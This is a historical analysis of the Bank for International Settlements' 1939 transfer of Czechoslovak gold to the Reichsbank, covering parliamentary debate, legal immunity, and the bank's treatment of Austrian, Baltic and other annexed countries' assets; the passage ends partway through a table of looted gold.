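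Members kept asking where the gold was. Simon did not know, and he was not sure how far he could press the Bank of England to tell him. He wrote to Norman that day to ask whether the Bank of England still held the gold. Norman replied on 30 May that the Bank of England held gold for the BIS from time to time and had no knowledge whether it belonged to the BIS or to the BIS's customers. This did not answer Simon's question. It was also misleading, because Norman's officials had been fairly sure in March that the No. 2 Account was the National Bank's, and by 31 March the gold transferred from it had gone. Norman could defend the letter's wording if "knowledge" meant documentary proof. But Simon had asked so that he could answer questions in the House, and on 5 June he told members that the Bank of England did not know whose gold it held for the BIS.

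On the same day, according to Hansard (1939), he reported the Law Officers' advice that the treaties barred the government from stopping the Bank of England, by legislation or otherwise, when the BIS ordered it to transfer gold. The Act of March 1939 did not cover such transfers, and even if it had, withholding consent would have broken the treaties. The Bank of England had no right to refuse the BIS's instructions. Lloyd George had suggested asking a court whether the Treasury could hold up the gold until somebody had settled who owned it, but the Treasury could not get such a ruling.

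The Law Officers evidently thought that the Bank of England had to obey its customer whether or not the immunity treaties applied to it. This ruled out an argument the *Financial News* had made a few days earlier, that the treaties bound only governments and so the Bank could have refused the order and waited for a court.

The advice did not address whether ministers could ask Norman and Niemeyer to protest in Basel, which would not have seized or blocked anything. When Pethick-Lawrence asked again about the two directors, Simon turned out not to have known that one of them chaired the BIS. Pressed on whether they would follow government policy in future, he said they were not British representatives in the relevant sense.

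Harold Macmillan, a government backbencher and later prime minister, asked why Britain did not use the arbitration provided for in the 1930 convention with Switzerland. Simon answered that, as far as he knew, there was no dispute about what the convention meant. This was circular, because Britain had signed the convention and could have raised a dispute. On 27 June, Neil Maclean raised the arbitration clause in the BIS's own statutes, and Simon said that it dealt with disputes over the interpretation or application of the statutes (Hansard, 1939). By then a ruling could have guided the BIS in future cases, but it could not have brought the gold back to London.

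### The sale of 1 June

While Simon was waiting for the Law Officers, the BIS sent the Bank of England another order, to sell £440,000 of gold from the BIS's No. 19 Account and send a further £420,000 to New York. The account held gold that the Reichsbank had shipped to London.

This time the Bank of England asked the Chancellor, Simon, before acting, and he said he would like the Law Officers' opinion. The BIS then asked the reason for the delay and complained that it was inconvenient because of payments due the next day. The Bank of England carried out the order on 1 June without waiting for the Law Officers, who later upheld its decision.

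The sums were small, and no record connects this gold to the gold that left Prague's account in March. The BIS's list includes two Reichsbank shipments into London in the weeks before, 2.5 tonnes from Bern and 1.8 tonnes from Brussels. It also includes 141 bars, worth about £420,000, that left London for New York on the liner *Champlain* on 3 June, but it records them as the BIS's own gold. Perhaps the BIS had bought them from the Reichsbank.

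Even so, the episode weakens the excuse that nobody could have paused the transfer in March. The Bank of England consulted the Treasury easily once it chose to, and nobody said the delay broke a treaty. The pause ended because the customer complained. Before the BIS board met on 12 June, Norman wrote to Simon that questions from certain members of the House had not changed his views, and that he would not alter the British directors' conduct towards the president.

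### The immunity in wartime

The treaties continued to protect German gold in London through the summer. Between 31 July and 11 August, the BIS shipped 10.5 tonnes from London directly to Berlin for the Reichsbank, in three consignments. On 25 August, The Spectator (1939) complained that the Chancellor had asked private firms to refrain from perfectly legal gold and currency dealings, but had been very reluctant to make a similar request of Norman over the Czechoslovak gold.

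Britain declared war on 3 September. The next day Norman wrote to Sir Richard Hopkins, a senior Treasury official, that he understood the government no longer considered itself bound to respect the BIS's full immunities in wartime. He objected to the decision but would accept it. Ministers had never publicly doubted the immunities, and the Law Officers had upheld them three months earlier. He wrote that neutral states would be surprised, and that enemy propagandists could say Britain ignored its international arrangements whenever that was convenient.

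Hopkins later sent him the government's decision. The Bank of England was to consult the Treasury before acting on any BIS order, and was not to act on any order that seemed likely to help the enemy. The Treasury would approve an order only if satisfied that it would not do so. The Bank of England was to stop a BIS order that was already waiting while the Treasury asked who owned the assets. Neutral countries would still get their gold once the Treasury was satisfied that it was theirs.

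Norman was right about the text. The 1930 immunity covered wartime too, so the outbreak of war gave no legal reason to drop it. The government had told Parliament in June that it could do nothing without breaking a treaty, but in September it was prepared to depart from the treaty and got its way by writing to the Bank of England.

### The gold in Amsterdam and Bern

About five weeks into the war, the French asked the Foreign Office for help with more Czechoslovak gold. They believed that the National Bank had entrusted gold to the BIS and that it was now at the Dutch central bank in Amsterdam and the Swiss National Bank in Bern, and they wanted Niemeyer told to try to keep it from the Reichsbank. Provided the French directors joined in, the British government was willing to direct Niemeyer and Norman to protest and to ask the president to refuse any transfer for the time being, which was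 nearly what Fournier had proposed in March.

Norman decided that the Chancellor, Simon, should settle the question rather than he and Niemeyer, and went to see him on 10 October. The Bank of England's history describes a long and controversial meeting, whose attendees included Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary. That evening the Foreign Office telegraphed its agreement to Paris. The French, who thought that the state of war overrode political considerations, told their directors to do everything possible to stop the transfer.

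The gold in question was probably the 5.2 tonnes that the BIS had moved out of London for the National Bank on 24 August. That gold went to Bern and Amsterdam, the two cities that the French named, and the BIS's list has no other shipment for the National Bank between June 1938 and the end of the war. No source confirms that this was the gold, and the National Bank may have had other gold in either city.

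It is also unclear whether the protest worked. The BIS shipped no gold in September or October. On 6 November, in its first wartime shipment, it sent 163 bars weighing 2.0 tonnes from Bern to Berlin for the Reichsbank. These bars could have come from the Czechoslovak gold in Bern, but the Reichsbank had taken its own gold out of the city in July, and the BIS recorded the November bars only as the Reichsbank's.

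## Did the BIS act neutrally?

The BIS's defenders were right that it was neutral, but only in the procedural sense of treating every formally valid order alike, whatever the politics behind it. It did not practice protective neutrality, which means refusing to let one party use coercion to take what a custodian holds for another. A custodian can usually practice both, but in March 1939 the BIS could not, because the National Bank had signed its order with a German commissioner in the building.

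The transfer satisfied procedural neutrality, since the signatures were genuine and Beyen treated the order much as he would have treated one from Brussels or Stockholm. But it did not satisfy protective neutrality. The National Bank and the Reichsbank were both shareholders and customers of the BIS, and the Reichsbank had taken control of the National Bank. By treating their orders alike, the BIS in effect let the Reichsbank give instructions on the National Bank's account as well as its own.

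The *Financial News* reported from Paris on 30 May that French bankers objected that the BIS had acted as if the annexation had changed nothing (the cutting is in the file on FRASER). On that principle, Germany could exercise Czechoslovakia's rights abroad through "the simple use of force".

### The case for obeying the order

The BIS's statutes supported Beyen. Article 24, which Wrenn reprints, allowed the BIS to hold earmarked gold for central banks "transferable on their order", and made no exception for a bank in an occupied country. A *Financial Times* correspondent mentioned a rumour that the usual officials had not signed, but he considered the point a lawyer's quibble.

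Beyen could also argue that a bank should not decide who rules a country. On 25 May the MP Arthur Henderson told the Commons that the BIS, by releasing the gold, had recognised Germany as the lawful government of Bohemia and Moravia. Simon replied that he knew of no evidence for this. But refusing to release the gold would have looked like a ruling that the annexation was void, and governments themselves had not agreed on that. That same month British officials were discussing the frozen Czechoslovak assets with a German delegation, in talks that the *Manchester Guardian* linked to de facto recognition of the conquest. It would have been odd for a bank with a German minister on its board to take a firmer line than the British government.

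The best argument for obedience is that the BIS's other customers needed it to carry out their orders promptly. A central bank that deposits gold abroad wants it back on demand, above all in a crisis. In 1939 many European governments were under threat, and several were using the BIS to move their reserves to New York. A Polish or Belgian governor trying to move gold quickly would not have wanted BIS officials to question whether he was acting freely. If the BIS could delay an order because it suspected coercion, it might trap a threatened country's gold just when that country needed to move it.

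Some newspapers also defended the BIS. *The Times* thought the loss of the gold "somewhat trivial" beside everything else Czechoslovakia had suffered. The *Financial Times* argued on 7 June that rewriting the BIS's constitution to protect conquered clients would assume that Britain's new policy of resisting aggression was going to fail. But the change would only have required assuming that the policy might fail.

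Beyen blamed the governments that had appeased Hitler. In his memoir, as Wrenn retells it, he compared the affair to a story from Bucharest in which police surround a house full of gangsters and arrest a little man who laughs at the sight. He wrote that the BIS "was the little man and it did not even laugh".

The official British defence is narrower than any of these. In its history of the war years, the Bank of England complained that outsiders had "widely misunderstood" its conduct, and said openly that its account would mainly set out what Norman considered his duty and support the Bank's actions. It then showed that the treaties prevented governments from stopping the transfer. That is a good answer to people who blamed the Treasury, but it has no bearing on whether the BIS should have given the order, and the account does not discuss duress.

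The sovereignty argument is weaker than it looks, because Beyen could not carry out the order without taking a view on who ruled Prague and what that changed. Ash (2018), in *Venezuela, Nazi Gold and BIS Account No.17*, an article for a gold dealer that relies on the historian David Blaazer, writes that central bankers in Basel, Paris and London debated whether the National Bank still existed in Swiss law and whether the BIS should still take its instructions. They answered yes to both questions. The *Financial Times* correspondent pointed out that the National Bank had since become the Bank of Bohemia and Moravia and no longer included Slovakia's assets and liabilities in its returns. Some of the gold presumably belonged to Slovakia, in which case the BIS had followed the instructions of only one of the gold's owners.

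Beyen could also have left the gold where it was and given it to neither the Reichsbank nor the Czechs until a court had ruled. Germany would have called that political, with some justification. But if the court had then found for Germany, the Reichsbank would have lost a few months' use of the gold, whereas gold sent to Berlin would be hard to recover. The argument about other customers is harder to answer. It is a good reason not to delay orders on a vague suspicion of pressure, but it is much less persuasive when the customer's capital is under occupation and the order pays the occupier.

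### What the BIS knew by 20 March

The BIS has described its decision in several ways. On 30 May 1939, according to the *Daily Mail*, it announced that it had "been forced" to authorise the handover. A day later a Paris paper published Beyen's statement that nobody had put any pressure on the BIS. Today the BIS writes that it "decided to honour an order" which had been issued, "as it later transpired, under duress". "Decided" is the most candid of these words, since it concedes that the BIS had a choice. "Later transpired" is more doubtful. By the Monday after the order, 20 March, this much was known:

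| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | German troops occupy Prague | Everyone |
| 16 March | Simon tells the Commons that the Bank of England will consult the government before any unusual transfer of Czechoslovak gold | The public |
| 17 March | The Treasury extends the request to all financial institutions | The City of London |
| 18 March | Newspapers report that the Reichsbank has "taken over" the National Bank's gold | The public |
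| By 18 March | The National Bank warns that any order to transfer its gold will be given under duress | The Bank of England and the BIS, according to Blaazer |

The Treasury sent out its 17 March request through the Bank of England. Norman and Niemeyer, who both sat on the BIS board, almost certainly knew that the British government distrusted orders from Prague.

According to Ash, National Bank staff wired the British, the French and the BIS on the morning the Germans arrived, to say that any order to transfer gold to the Reichsbank would be "given under duress, and should be ignored". This has not been confirmed, but if the telegram reached Basel by 18 March, the BIS knew of the duress before it acted, and its present wording is wrong.

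The warning probably existed, though it would be good to see the text, because Ash is reporting Blaazer's findings at second hand and is careless elsewhere, for example in dating the first press stories to early May. It is also strange that the Czechoslovak government later relied on Malík's letters to prove duress, when a telegram from the day of the invasion would have been far better evidence. But Blaazer worked from archival documents, and a telegram to London could have survived in Britain after the Czechs had lost their copy.

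Beyen had reason to suspect duress even without a telegram. On 1 June, a *Financial News* columnist signing as "P. E.", almost certainly the journalist Paul Einzig, argued that the order itself was evidence of duress, because the National Bank would never freely have given instructions so plainly against its interests. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a central bank to give 23 tonnes of gold to an invader's central bank three days after the invasion.

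The BIS's wording is defensible if "transpired" means "was proved", since Malík's letter of October 1939 may have been the first direct testimony from a signatory. But even without proof, Beyen could have waited a week before acting.

He had also said that the BIS had no means of finding out whether its customer had acted under German coercion. By December 1939, however, the BIS had found a way to ask questions. In a declaration of wartime conduct that it sent to its members that month and reprinted in 1997, it undertook to "demand from its correspondents appropriate statements" before a transaction, to make sure that it was not helping one country at war to do business in an enemy's market or currency. The declaration still offered little to an occupied country, because its rules dealt with countries at war with each other, and Germany and Czechoslovakia were not at war in March 1939.

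### Appeasement, solidarity or naivety

The BIS's critics disagree mainly about motive, and most of them write about Norman rather than Beyen. Lebor (2013), in *The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler’s war machine*, says the Bank of England "willingly handed over" the gold, and counts this as a second betrayal of Czechoslovakia after Munich. Brown and Simonnot (2020), in *How Gold Financed Nazi Germany*, call it "the Bank of England's delivery" of the gold. Yet Georges Bonnet, the French foreign minister, told a parliamentary committee in June 1939 that Beyen had made the transfer himself. Norman could have objected to the transfer, but he did not make the decision.

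Blaazer makes the most careful case against Norman in his 2005 article *Finance and the End of Appeasement*. In a passage Ash quotes, he writes that responsibility "rests with Montagu Norman", who could have stopped the transfer "with a word" and knew both whose gold it was and where it was going. That may overrate Norman's influence, because no one can know whether Beyen would have listened. Blaazer calls the transfer "an act of appeasement" but does not mean that ministers ordered it. Wrenn quotes him as arguing that Norman and his officials acted "in strict accordance with the Bank's wider objectives", and that the considerations behind their decision also played a large part in the government's policy of appeasement.

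Wrenn rejects the view that Norman was carrying out government policy, because it doesn't explain why he kept the government uninformed. Wrenn gives more weight to Norman's friendship with Hjalmar Schacht, the former president of the Reichsbank, whom Norman visited in Berlin in January 1939 against the Foreign Office's advice. But Hitler dismissed Schacht that month, so helping the Reichsbank in March was no longer a favour to him. Blaazer also notes that Norman had supported Germany in financial matters since before the Nazis came to power.

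Roufos (2024) argues in *The First Cause of Stability of Our Currency is the Concentration Camp* that the friendship was a symptom of how central bankers in general had come to see themselves, as a separate caste, loyal to one another and suspicious of elected politicians. He thinks this attitude grew out of the doctrine, which Norman had argued for since 1921, that central banks should be independent of governments. He writes that the transfer required no Nazis, only central bankers.

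Some of Roufos's evidence does not support his argument. He cites an American telegram reporting that the British government had assured a German delegation that it would not object to the transfer. But according to the American Embassy, the delegation came to London in May, and the gold had already been transferred in March. He also argues that the British revealed their political motives in October 1939, when they decided that "the state of war overrides political considerations", but in the Bank of England's history that phrase describes the French view.

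Roufos is more persuasive about the Bank of England's claim that it wanted to keep the BIS alive to help solve post-war problems. He calls this an excuse made up afterwards, since most central bankers did not expect a war in early 1939. The claim certainly cannot explain what Norman did in March, though the Bank of England used it only to explain its wartime policy. But Norman did have a similar concern in March, when he gave the future of the BIS as his reason for turning down the French proposals.

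Loyalty to the BIS explains more of Norman's conduct than a wish to please Germany does. The Bank of England kept the National Bank's own 27 tonnes from Germany, as the government had asked. If Norman had been set on appeasing Hitler, he might have tried to release that gold too. In September 1939, with Britain at war, he was still defending the BIS's immunity against his own government. He seems to have cared more about the institution than about who benefited from it, and this helped Germany.

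In *Gold looting by Germany was ignored*, the historian Neville Wylie attributes to the Bank of England "a naive belief in the BIS's neutrality and integrity". He was writing mostly about the war years, when the Bank accepted the BIS's assurance that a shipment to Portugal contained 3.3 tons of gold, though post-war investigators put the amount at 20 tons. He was harsher about 1939 when the Bank released new archive material in 2013, saying, in words Ash quotes, that Norman had "knowingly connived in the sale of plundered gold". These judgements are compatible, since Norman could have been naive about the BIS and still have understood what this order would do.

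The fullest history of the BIS in these years is Gianni Toniolo's *Central Bank Cooperation at the Bank for International Settlements* (2005), written with the help of the BIS historian Piet Clement. It draws on the BIS's archives and is Wrenn's source for Beyen's letter about Fournier's refusal to act. Wrenn complains that Norman is "missing in action" from this account and that Toniolo protects the BIS's reputation. A history that concentrates on Fournier's failings does make the BIS look better, but Wrenn's complaint depends partly on his belief that Norman personally approved the transfer, for which there is little evidence.

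### The BIS's money in Germany

Beyen had a financial reason to keep Germany content. In September 1939 the BIS had 294 million Swiss gold francs invested there, about $96 million at the bank's own exchange rate, out of total resources of 509 million francs. In March, when Beyen made his decision, the bank's resources were 606.5 million francs. If its German investments were the same size then, they made up a little under half of the total.

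The investments were also large compared with what the BIS could afford to lose, since its shareholders had paid in only 125 million francs of capital. By refusing the order, Beyen might have put 294 million francs of the BIS's own assets at risk to protect the gold in Prague's account, which was worth about 80 million.

Germany had also shown it was willing to default. In 1934 it stopped servicing most of the foreign loans it had taken out to pay reparations, but it kept paying the BIS interest on its investments in Germany. The BIS therefore had a privilege that other creditors had lost, and Germany could have withdrawn it at any time.

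This shows that the BIS had a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict affected its decision. No known minute or letter shows Beyen mentioning the investments in connection with the gold, and none shows the Reichsbank threatening to stop paying. Beyen denied that anyone had pressed him, but this is weak evidence that the conflict had no effect, because such an important debtor would hardly have needed to make a threat. P. E. remarked that if Beyen was telling the truth, the BIS had been so anxious to oblige Berlin that it did so without being asked.

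Some evidence suggests that the BIS was not acting only to protect its German income. Auboin worked for the same bank, with the same money in Germany, and wanted to delay. Beyen also refused to let the Reichsbank cast the votes attached to the National Bank's shares, which it presumably wanted to do, and according to Wrenn, who cites Lebor's book on the BIS, he would not transfer the shares to it either. A bank that was simply afraid of losing its German income would probably have given way on the shares as well. But shares affect who controls the BIS, and Beyen may have guarded that more carefully than a customer's gold. The Baltic gold that the BIS declined to release to the Soviet Union in 1940 is a better test, because the BIS had no comparable investments there.

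Preserving the BIS is better documented as a motive, at least for Norman, but it was not clearly a reason to pay, and if Beyen paid to save the bank, he misjudged the danger. *The Times* warned on 1 June that the BIS might have to close if even a few countries withdrew their deposits, and that the affair could well put countries off using it. The *Financial Times* correspondent counted 83,814 of the BIS's 200,000 votes in the hands of the Axis powers and countries likely to sympathise with them, and feared that the democracies would withdraw their support if the BIS did not explain itself. Deposits fell by 18 million francs in May, the month the story broke, though depositors had many other reasons to be afraid that spring.

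### What difference would a trust have made?

The National Bank's gold in London was earmarked, according to a BIS note that Wrenn quotes. The 1,845 bars therefore belonged to the National Bank, and the BIS was only looking after them. This is presumably why the *Financial Times* found no sign of the transfer in the BIS's balance sheets. Beyen told reporters that the gold did not belong to the BIS, and seemed to treat this as leaving him nothing to examine. It could equally have been a reason for him to be more careful with the gold.

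Earmarking does not create a trust, because the custodian still has to release the bars when the depositor gives a valid order. The BIS held this gold under a banker's mandate, so George Strauss's charge of breach of trust fails. Wrenn argues that the BIS had more freedom, because Article 24 also allowed "such other measures as the Board may think advisable". That phrase comes at the end of a list of banking services, and is hard to read as a power to ignore a customer's instructions.

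A banker and a trustee differ most when they are unsure whether an order is valid. A banker who refuses a valid order is generally liable to his customer, so when in doubt he has reason to pay. A trustee who wrongly pays out is liable to the beneficiaries, so he has reason to hold on to the assets and ask a court. Beyen had the same evidence of duress that a trustee would have had, but his legal position was a banker's, so he had reason to pay rather than wait.

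It did not compel Beyen to pay at once. P. E. wrote that in broadly similar cases banks had often protected their clients by refusing to carry out instructions until a court had ruled. He added that some British banks still held substantial Austrian assets, and that the German authorities had never sued for them in England. If P. E. was right, waiting carried little risk, and a careful banker could have waited without claiming to be a trustee. Beyen is better criticised for not waiting than for breach of trust.

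Under a trust, someone would have had to decide who the beneficiary was. Strauss thought it was the people of Czechoslovakia, but by the time Beyen received the order, Slovakia had broken away under German protection, and Bohemia and Moravia were a German protectorate. Dividing the gold among the possible claimants might have taken a trustee years and involved several courts. But the trustee could have refused the Reichsbank without first settling how to divide the gold, because the Reichsbank had no claim to be a beneficiary.

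The form of the account also determined who could complain. The BIS held it under a banker's mandate, so it answered to its customer, the National Bank, which could do nothing after 15 March without Müller's approval. If the account had been a trust, its beneficiaries could have objected from abroad, whatever Müller made the directors sign. Malík wrote from Paris in October, but he was a former official of a customer that had not complained, so the BIS owed him little more than the acknowledgement it sent.

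## How did the BIS treat other claimants whose countries were annexed or at war?

The BIS had no settled way of treating customers whose countries had lost their independence. It accepted Germany's takeover of Austria in 1938 much as it accepted the takeover of Czechoslovakia a year later. In 1940, however, it evidently withheld Baltic gold from the Soviet Union. During the war it withheld dividends from three countries that Germany and its allies had occupied, but let the Reichsbank handle the dividends of two others.

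### Austria in 1938

Within days of invading Austria in March 1938, Germany passed a law to liquidate the Austrian National Bank. According to the OeNB, Austria's present central bank, Reichsbank officials took charge in Vienna and sent all its gold and foreign currency to Berlin. The gold weighed 78.3 tonnes, more than three times what Prague lost in London. Austria got back 50.2 tonnes after the war.

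In its annual report for 1938–39, the BIS (1939) described the Reichsbank's takeover of Austria's central bank as a matter of bookkeeping. It reported that the Reichsbank had opened a branch in Vienna, entered the Austrian reserves under "sundry assets" and compensated the Austrian bank's shareholders with German Treasury bonds.

Müller needed the directors' signatures in Prague because the National Bank still existed and was still the customer. In Austria, Germany had abolished the Austrian National Bank, so the Reichsbank could claim to be its successor. Foreign governments hardly resisted, and Britain handed over Austrian assets.

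It is unclear whether the BIS was holding any Austrian gold or deposits at the time. Butterworth's view that Austria was a precedent for paying suggests the BIS had released whatever it held.

The evidence is better for Austria's votes, which the Reichsbank had almost certainly taken over by the spring of 1939. Under the BIS's statutes, a country's central bank could cast the votes attached to the shares issued in that country. That spring the Reichsbank had 23,772 votes, while the central banks of Britain, France, Belgium and Italy had 19,772 each. The difference of 4,000 was the usual allotment of a smaller member, and the BIS no longer listed an Austrian bank.

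The same list still showed the National Bank in Prague with 4,000 votes, with a note that the question of the Czechoslovak voting rights "has not yet been determined". The Prague bank had survived under a new name and Slovakia had set up a central bank, so at least two possible claimants existed besides the Reichsbank. Austria had no claimant besides the Reichsbank. The BIS seems to have accepted a German claim more readily when nobody was left to dispute it.

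### Trustee for the bondholders

The BIS was more combative when it acted as a trustee. In 1930 the Austrian government sold bonds in several countries, secured on state revenues that had to pass through an account the BIS held as trustee. Austria paid punctually until the annexation. After April 1938 the revenues stopped passing through the account, and from 1 June Germany also withheld the monthly instalments.

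By then the BIS had received five of the six instalments it needed for the interest due on 1 July, so holders of the American, British and Dutch, Italian and Swiss issues got only five-sixths of their interest. Holders of the Swedish issue got all of theirs because that issue had cash left in its sinking fund, the money set aside for redeeming bonds.

The German authorities also chose exchange rates that suited them. They required payment on the bonds issued in Austria at 0.67 Reichsmarks to the schilling, but converted the trustee's own schilling balances at 0.50, arguing that these were foreign claims. When the BIS used those balances, it therefore spent 134 schillings for every 100 it paid an Austrian bondholder.

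The BIS "emphatically protested" and reserved the bondholders' rights. Germany answered that it had not legally inherited Austria's loans, although the Reichsbank had taken Austria's gold and, it seems, its votes in Basel. There is no sign that the BIS tried to make the votes conditional on payment of the debts. Still, it protested more firmly than some others. When the trustees of two later Austrian loans complained to Germany in June 1938, the Italian trustee refused to join them, according to the Bay of Plenty Times' *Loan Interest* (1938).

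The Young Loan had already shown that a trustee's protest could achieve little. Germany had issued these bonds in several currencies in 1930 and was supposed to pay the BIS, which would pay the bondholders in each country. From 1 July 1934 Germany gave the BIS none of the foreign currency needed for these payments. Instead it made separate agreements with individual governments, so what bondholders received came to depend on where they lived. A Treasury minister told the Commons in 1937 that, under an agreement of November 1934, Germany had promised full interest on bonds that were in British ownership on 15 June 1934. He thought it would serve no useful purpose to complain about the default on the sinking fund (Hansard, 1937). Bondholders not covered by any agreement could have Reichsmarks at the official rate, with restrictions on their use. Americans also did badly out of the Dawes Loan,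 an earlier German reparations loan. The Wairarapa Daily Times' *German Debt Default* (1935) reports that the US ambassador in Berlin protested in April 1935 over £400,000 of interest that Germany had not paid them.

The BIS considered these agreements incompatible with the General Bond, the master contract for the loan, but it was not a party to them and did not help carry them out. A trustee's main power is to refuse to hand over what it holds, and for the Young Loan bondholders the BIS held little except Germany's promise to pay. It could not make Germany keep that promise or stop governments from bargaining for their own citizens.

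The BIS was also in an awkward position because, as an investor, it was still collecting interest from a debtor that had stopped paying some of the people it was trustee for. There is no evidence that this softened its objections, but a private trustee in the same position would have had to explain itself.

A trust could have protected Czechoslovakia better than it protected the Young Loan's bondholders, who were waiting for money that was still in Germany. The Czechoslovak gold was in London in the BIS's name, and Germany could not get it without the BIS's cooperation, so a trustee's refusal would have had much more effect.

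### The Baltic gold

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in August. The United States refused to recognise the annexation, and Britain never accepted it in law. The three central banks were very small shareholders in the BIS. Latvia and Lithuania had 500 votes each and Estonia had 100.

The BIS evidently kept some of the gold that annexed countries had deposited with it. According to Latvijas Banka's *Recovery of Latvia's Gold* (2017), Latvia's central bank recovered 7.7 tons of gold between November 1991 and May 1994 from the BIS, the Bank of England, the Bank of France and the US Federal Reserve. The simplest explanation is that the BIS had kept its part of this gold for half a century. Its archives support this, since a guide by the BIS (1998) lists a 1940–1967 file on the Baltic central banks' gold deposits and the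 claims of Baltic nationals. The BIS usually destroys routine banking records after ten years, but it kept those of the three Baltic central banks and the Reichsbank.

It is less clear how the BIS kept the gold from Moscow. It may have rejected a formal order to pay the Soviet State Bank, or it may just have blocked the accounts. Its legal ground is also uncertain, which matters for the comparison with 1939. If the BIS decided that the Baltic banks' new managers could not speak for them, it had asked the question that Beyen declined to ask about Prague. If it decided to wait only because there might be two claimants, it treated the gold as it had treated the Czechoslovak votes.

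The Baltic accounts stayed open after annexation. According to the BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997), on 18 November 1940 it transferred 6.5 grams of gold from the Reichsbank to Eesti Pank, the Estonian central bank, to settle a postal bill. So three months after the annexation, the BIS still had an account in the Estonian bank's name and was accepting payments into it.

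Since March 1939, the BIS had been through a public scandal over the Czechoslovak gold, and Thomas McKittrick had succeeded Beyen as president in January 1940. The Soviet Union, unlike Germany, was not a shareholder and had nobody on the board, and the BIS had no large investments there. Any of these could explain why the BIS acted differently, and we cannot tell from the Baltic case alone which of them mattered. But Germany occupied the three countries in 1941, and the BIS apparently did not release the gold to the Germans either. It is unclear whether the Germans asked for it. If they did, the BIS's fear for its German investments did not decide the matter.

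The Baltic banks also had gold at the Bank of England in their own names, and the British government could act on this gold as it had on the National Bank's own account in 1939. It prohibited the transfer of any assets held in Britain by people, firms and institutions in the Baltic states. Viscount Caldecote confirmed in the House of Lords on 13 August 1940 that this included gold (Hansard (1940)). But ministers did not rule out a deal. The Evening Post's *The Baltic Gold* (1940) reports that the government was carefully considering the Soviet view, and that a minister, R. A. Butler, saw no reason why the two sides should not reach a settlement.

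The freeze kept the Baltic gold at the Bank of England from the Soviet Union, but Britain later sold it. In June 1967 the Labour government sold the 460,220 ounces, about 14.3 tonnes, for £5.8 million, as a minister told the Lords two years later (Hansard (1969)). The government used the proceeds to benefit British holders of Baltic debts. When Estonia became independent again, Britain had to find other gold to give it. In an exchange of notes published by the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1992), Britain agreed to transfer about 154,755 ounces, or 4.8 tonnes, to settle Estonia's claim to the gold that the Bank of England had held for it on 16 June 1940.

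The BIS's immunity kept Britain from saving the Czechoslovak gold in 1939, but it would also have kept Britain from selling any Baltic gold that the BIS held in London. The British government protected gold held in a depositor's own name from invaders, but the depositor had to trust the government not to spend it.

### The neutrality declaration of December 1939

Between the Czechoslovak and Baltic cases, the BIS wrote down rules for its conduct in wartime. In its declaration of 18 December 1939, the BIS promised to carry out only operations that were "above reproach" for belligerents and neutrals alike. There were three rules:

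1. It would carry out no operation for a belligerent's central bank in the market or currency of a country with which that belligerent was at war.
2. It would not use its own assets in a belligerent country to make payments to that country's enemy. Nor would it hold gold or other assets there in its own name for an enemy central bank.
3. It would make inquiries before each transaction to check that the first two rules allowed it.

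The second half of rule 2 describes what the BIS did in March 1939, when it held gold in London in its own name for the Reichsbank. The rule would have forbidden this if Britain and Germany had already been at war, but it would not have stopped the BIS from moving an occupied country's gold to the Reichsbank in neutral Bern.

The BIS knew that occupied and annexed countries raised a separate problem. In its next annual report, the BIS (1940) wrote that "questions arising in relation to countries whose status had been changed" had caused it difficulties, which it had overcome with due regard to its own interests and its clients'. It also said it had been following the December rules since September.

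The rules could be hard to apply even to a small transaction. When war broke out, the Reichsbank still had 59.6 kilograms of gold in London, worth about $67,000, in the BIS account it used for postal payments. Rule 2 did not allow the BIS to keep the gold there, but moving it was arguably an operation for the Reichsbank on the London market, which rule 1 did not allow. On 14 October 1939, six weeks into the war, the BIS moved the balance to Bern. It had suggested the same change to all the central banks that used these accounts, so this was not a special favour to the Reichsbank. But the balance left London under the BIS's name, and the BIS adds in a footnote that the Bank of England would not have known who owned the account.

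The United States did not rely on the declaration. Before the war it had rejected a proposal by several BIS member countries to guarantee that the bank could move its funds freely in wartime. In July 1942 it refused to let the BIS transfer $1 million from New York to the Swiss National Bank, according to the US government report *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*. Dean Acheson, the assistant secretary of state, later explained that the Axis might seize control of the BIS and run it in the Axis's interests. He was worried less about the BIS's own intentions than about who might give it orders, a danger Beyen had overlooked in Prague.

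### Who received the dividends?

The BIS paid its shareholders a dividend every year, and in wartime it had to decide who should receive the money due to an occupied country. In full years it paid 37.5 Swiss gold francs a share, so a bank with 4,000 shares was due 150,000 francs, equivalent to about 44 kilograms of gold. The BIS treated the central banks as follows:

| Central bank | Who controlled the country | What the BIS did |
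|---|---|---|
| Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia | Germany and its allies | Blocked the dividend from 1940–41 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | The Soviet Union, then Germany | Blocked the dividend from 1940–41 |
| Bohemia-Moravia, the Netherlands | Germany | Paid through the Reichsbank, 1941–44 |
| Finland | Its own government, fighting alongside Germany | Paid through the Reichsbank, 1941–42 only |

When the BIS paid dividends through the Reichsbank, the Reichsbank deducted them from the monthly interest it owed the BIS and undertook to pay the central banks itself, so the BIS sent no money to Berlin. It is unclear how much of the dividend money reached Prague or Amsterdam.

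The presence of a rival claimant abroad does not by itself explain why the BIS treated these countries differently, though it would be a good reason to block a payment. Norway, Greece and Yugoslavia had governments in exile, but so did the Netherlands, and by 1941 Britain had recognised a Czechoslovak one too. The BIS gives no reason for the difference. It may have cared more about whether part of the central bank's own management had escaped, but this is a guess.

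The blocked dividends count against the charge that the BIS always gave Germany what it wanted. Germany controlled Norway and much of Greece and Yugoslavia, and could have used the money. But the BIS risked much less by blocking 150,000 francs a year than it would have by refusing to hand over 23 tonnes of gold.

Yugoslavia's case is less clear. Before Germany attacked the country on 6 April 1941, the BIS had been transferring gold from the Reichsbank's account to the National Bank of Yugoslavia, in payments meant for the Yugoslav railways. According to the BIS, it delivered 15 more bars to the National Bank on 8 April and another seven on 29 April, after the country had surrendered. It is not known who was acting for the National Bank by then. If it was an official in exile, the BIS may have helped to keep the gold from the Germans, but if it was someone under German control, this case was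 like the transfer of the Czechoslovak gold.

### Gold stolen from the BIS's own members

The Reichsbank delivered 13.5 tonnes of gold to the BIS during the war, more than half of it as interest on the BIS's investments in Germany. In 1943 it was usually paying about 102 kilograms twice a month. After the war, Allied investigators compared the BIS's books with captured records from the Reichsbank and the Prussian Mint. They found that the Germans had looted 3,738 kilograms of this gold from other central banks:

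| Looted from | Fine gold (kg) |
|---|---|
| The Netherlands | 2,094 |
| Belgium | 1,607 |
| Italy | 37 |

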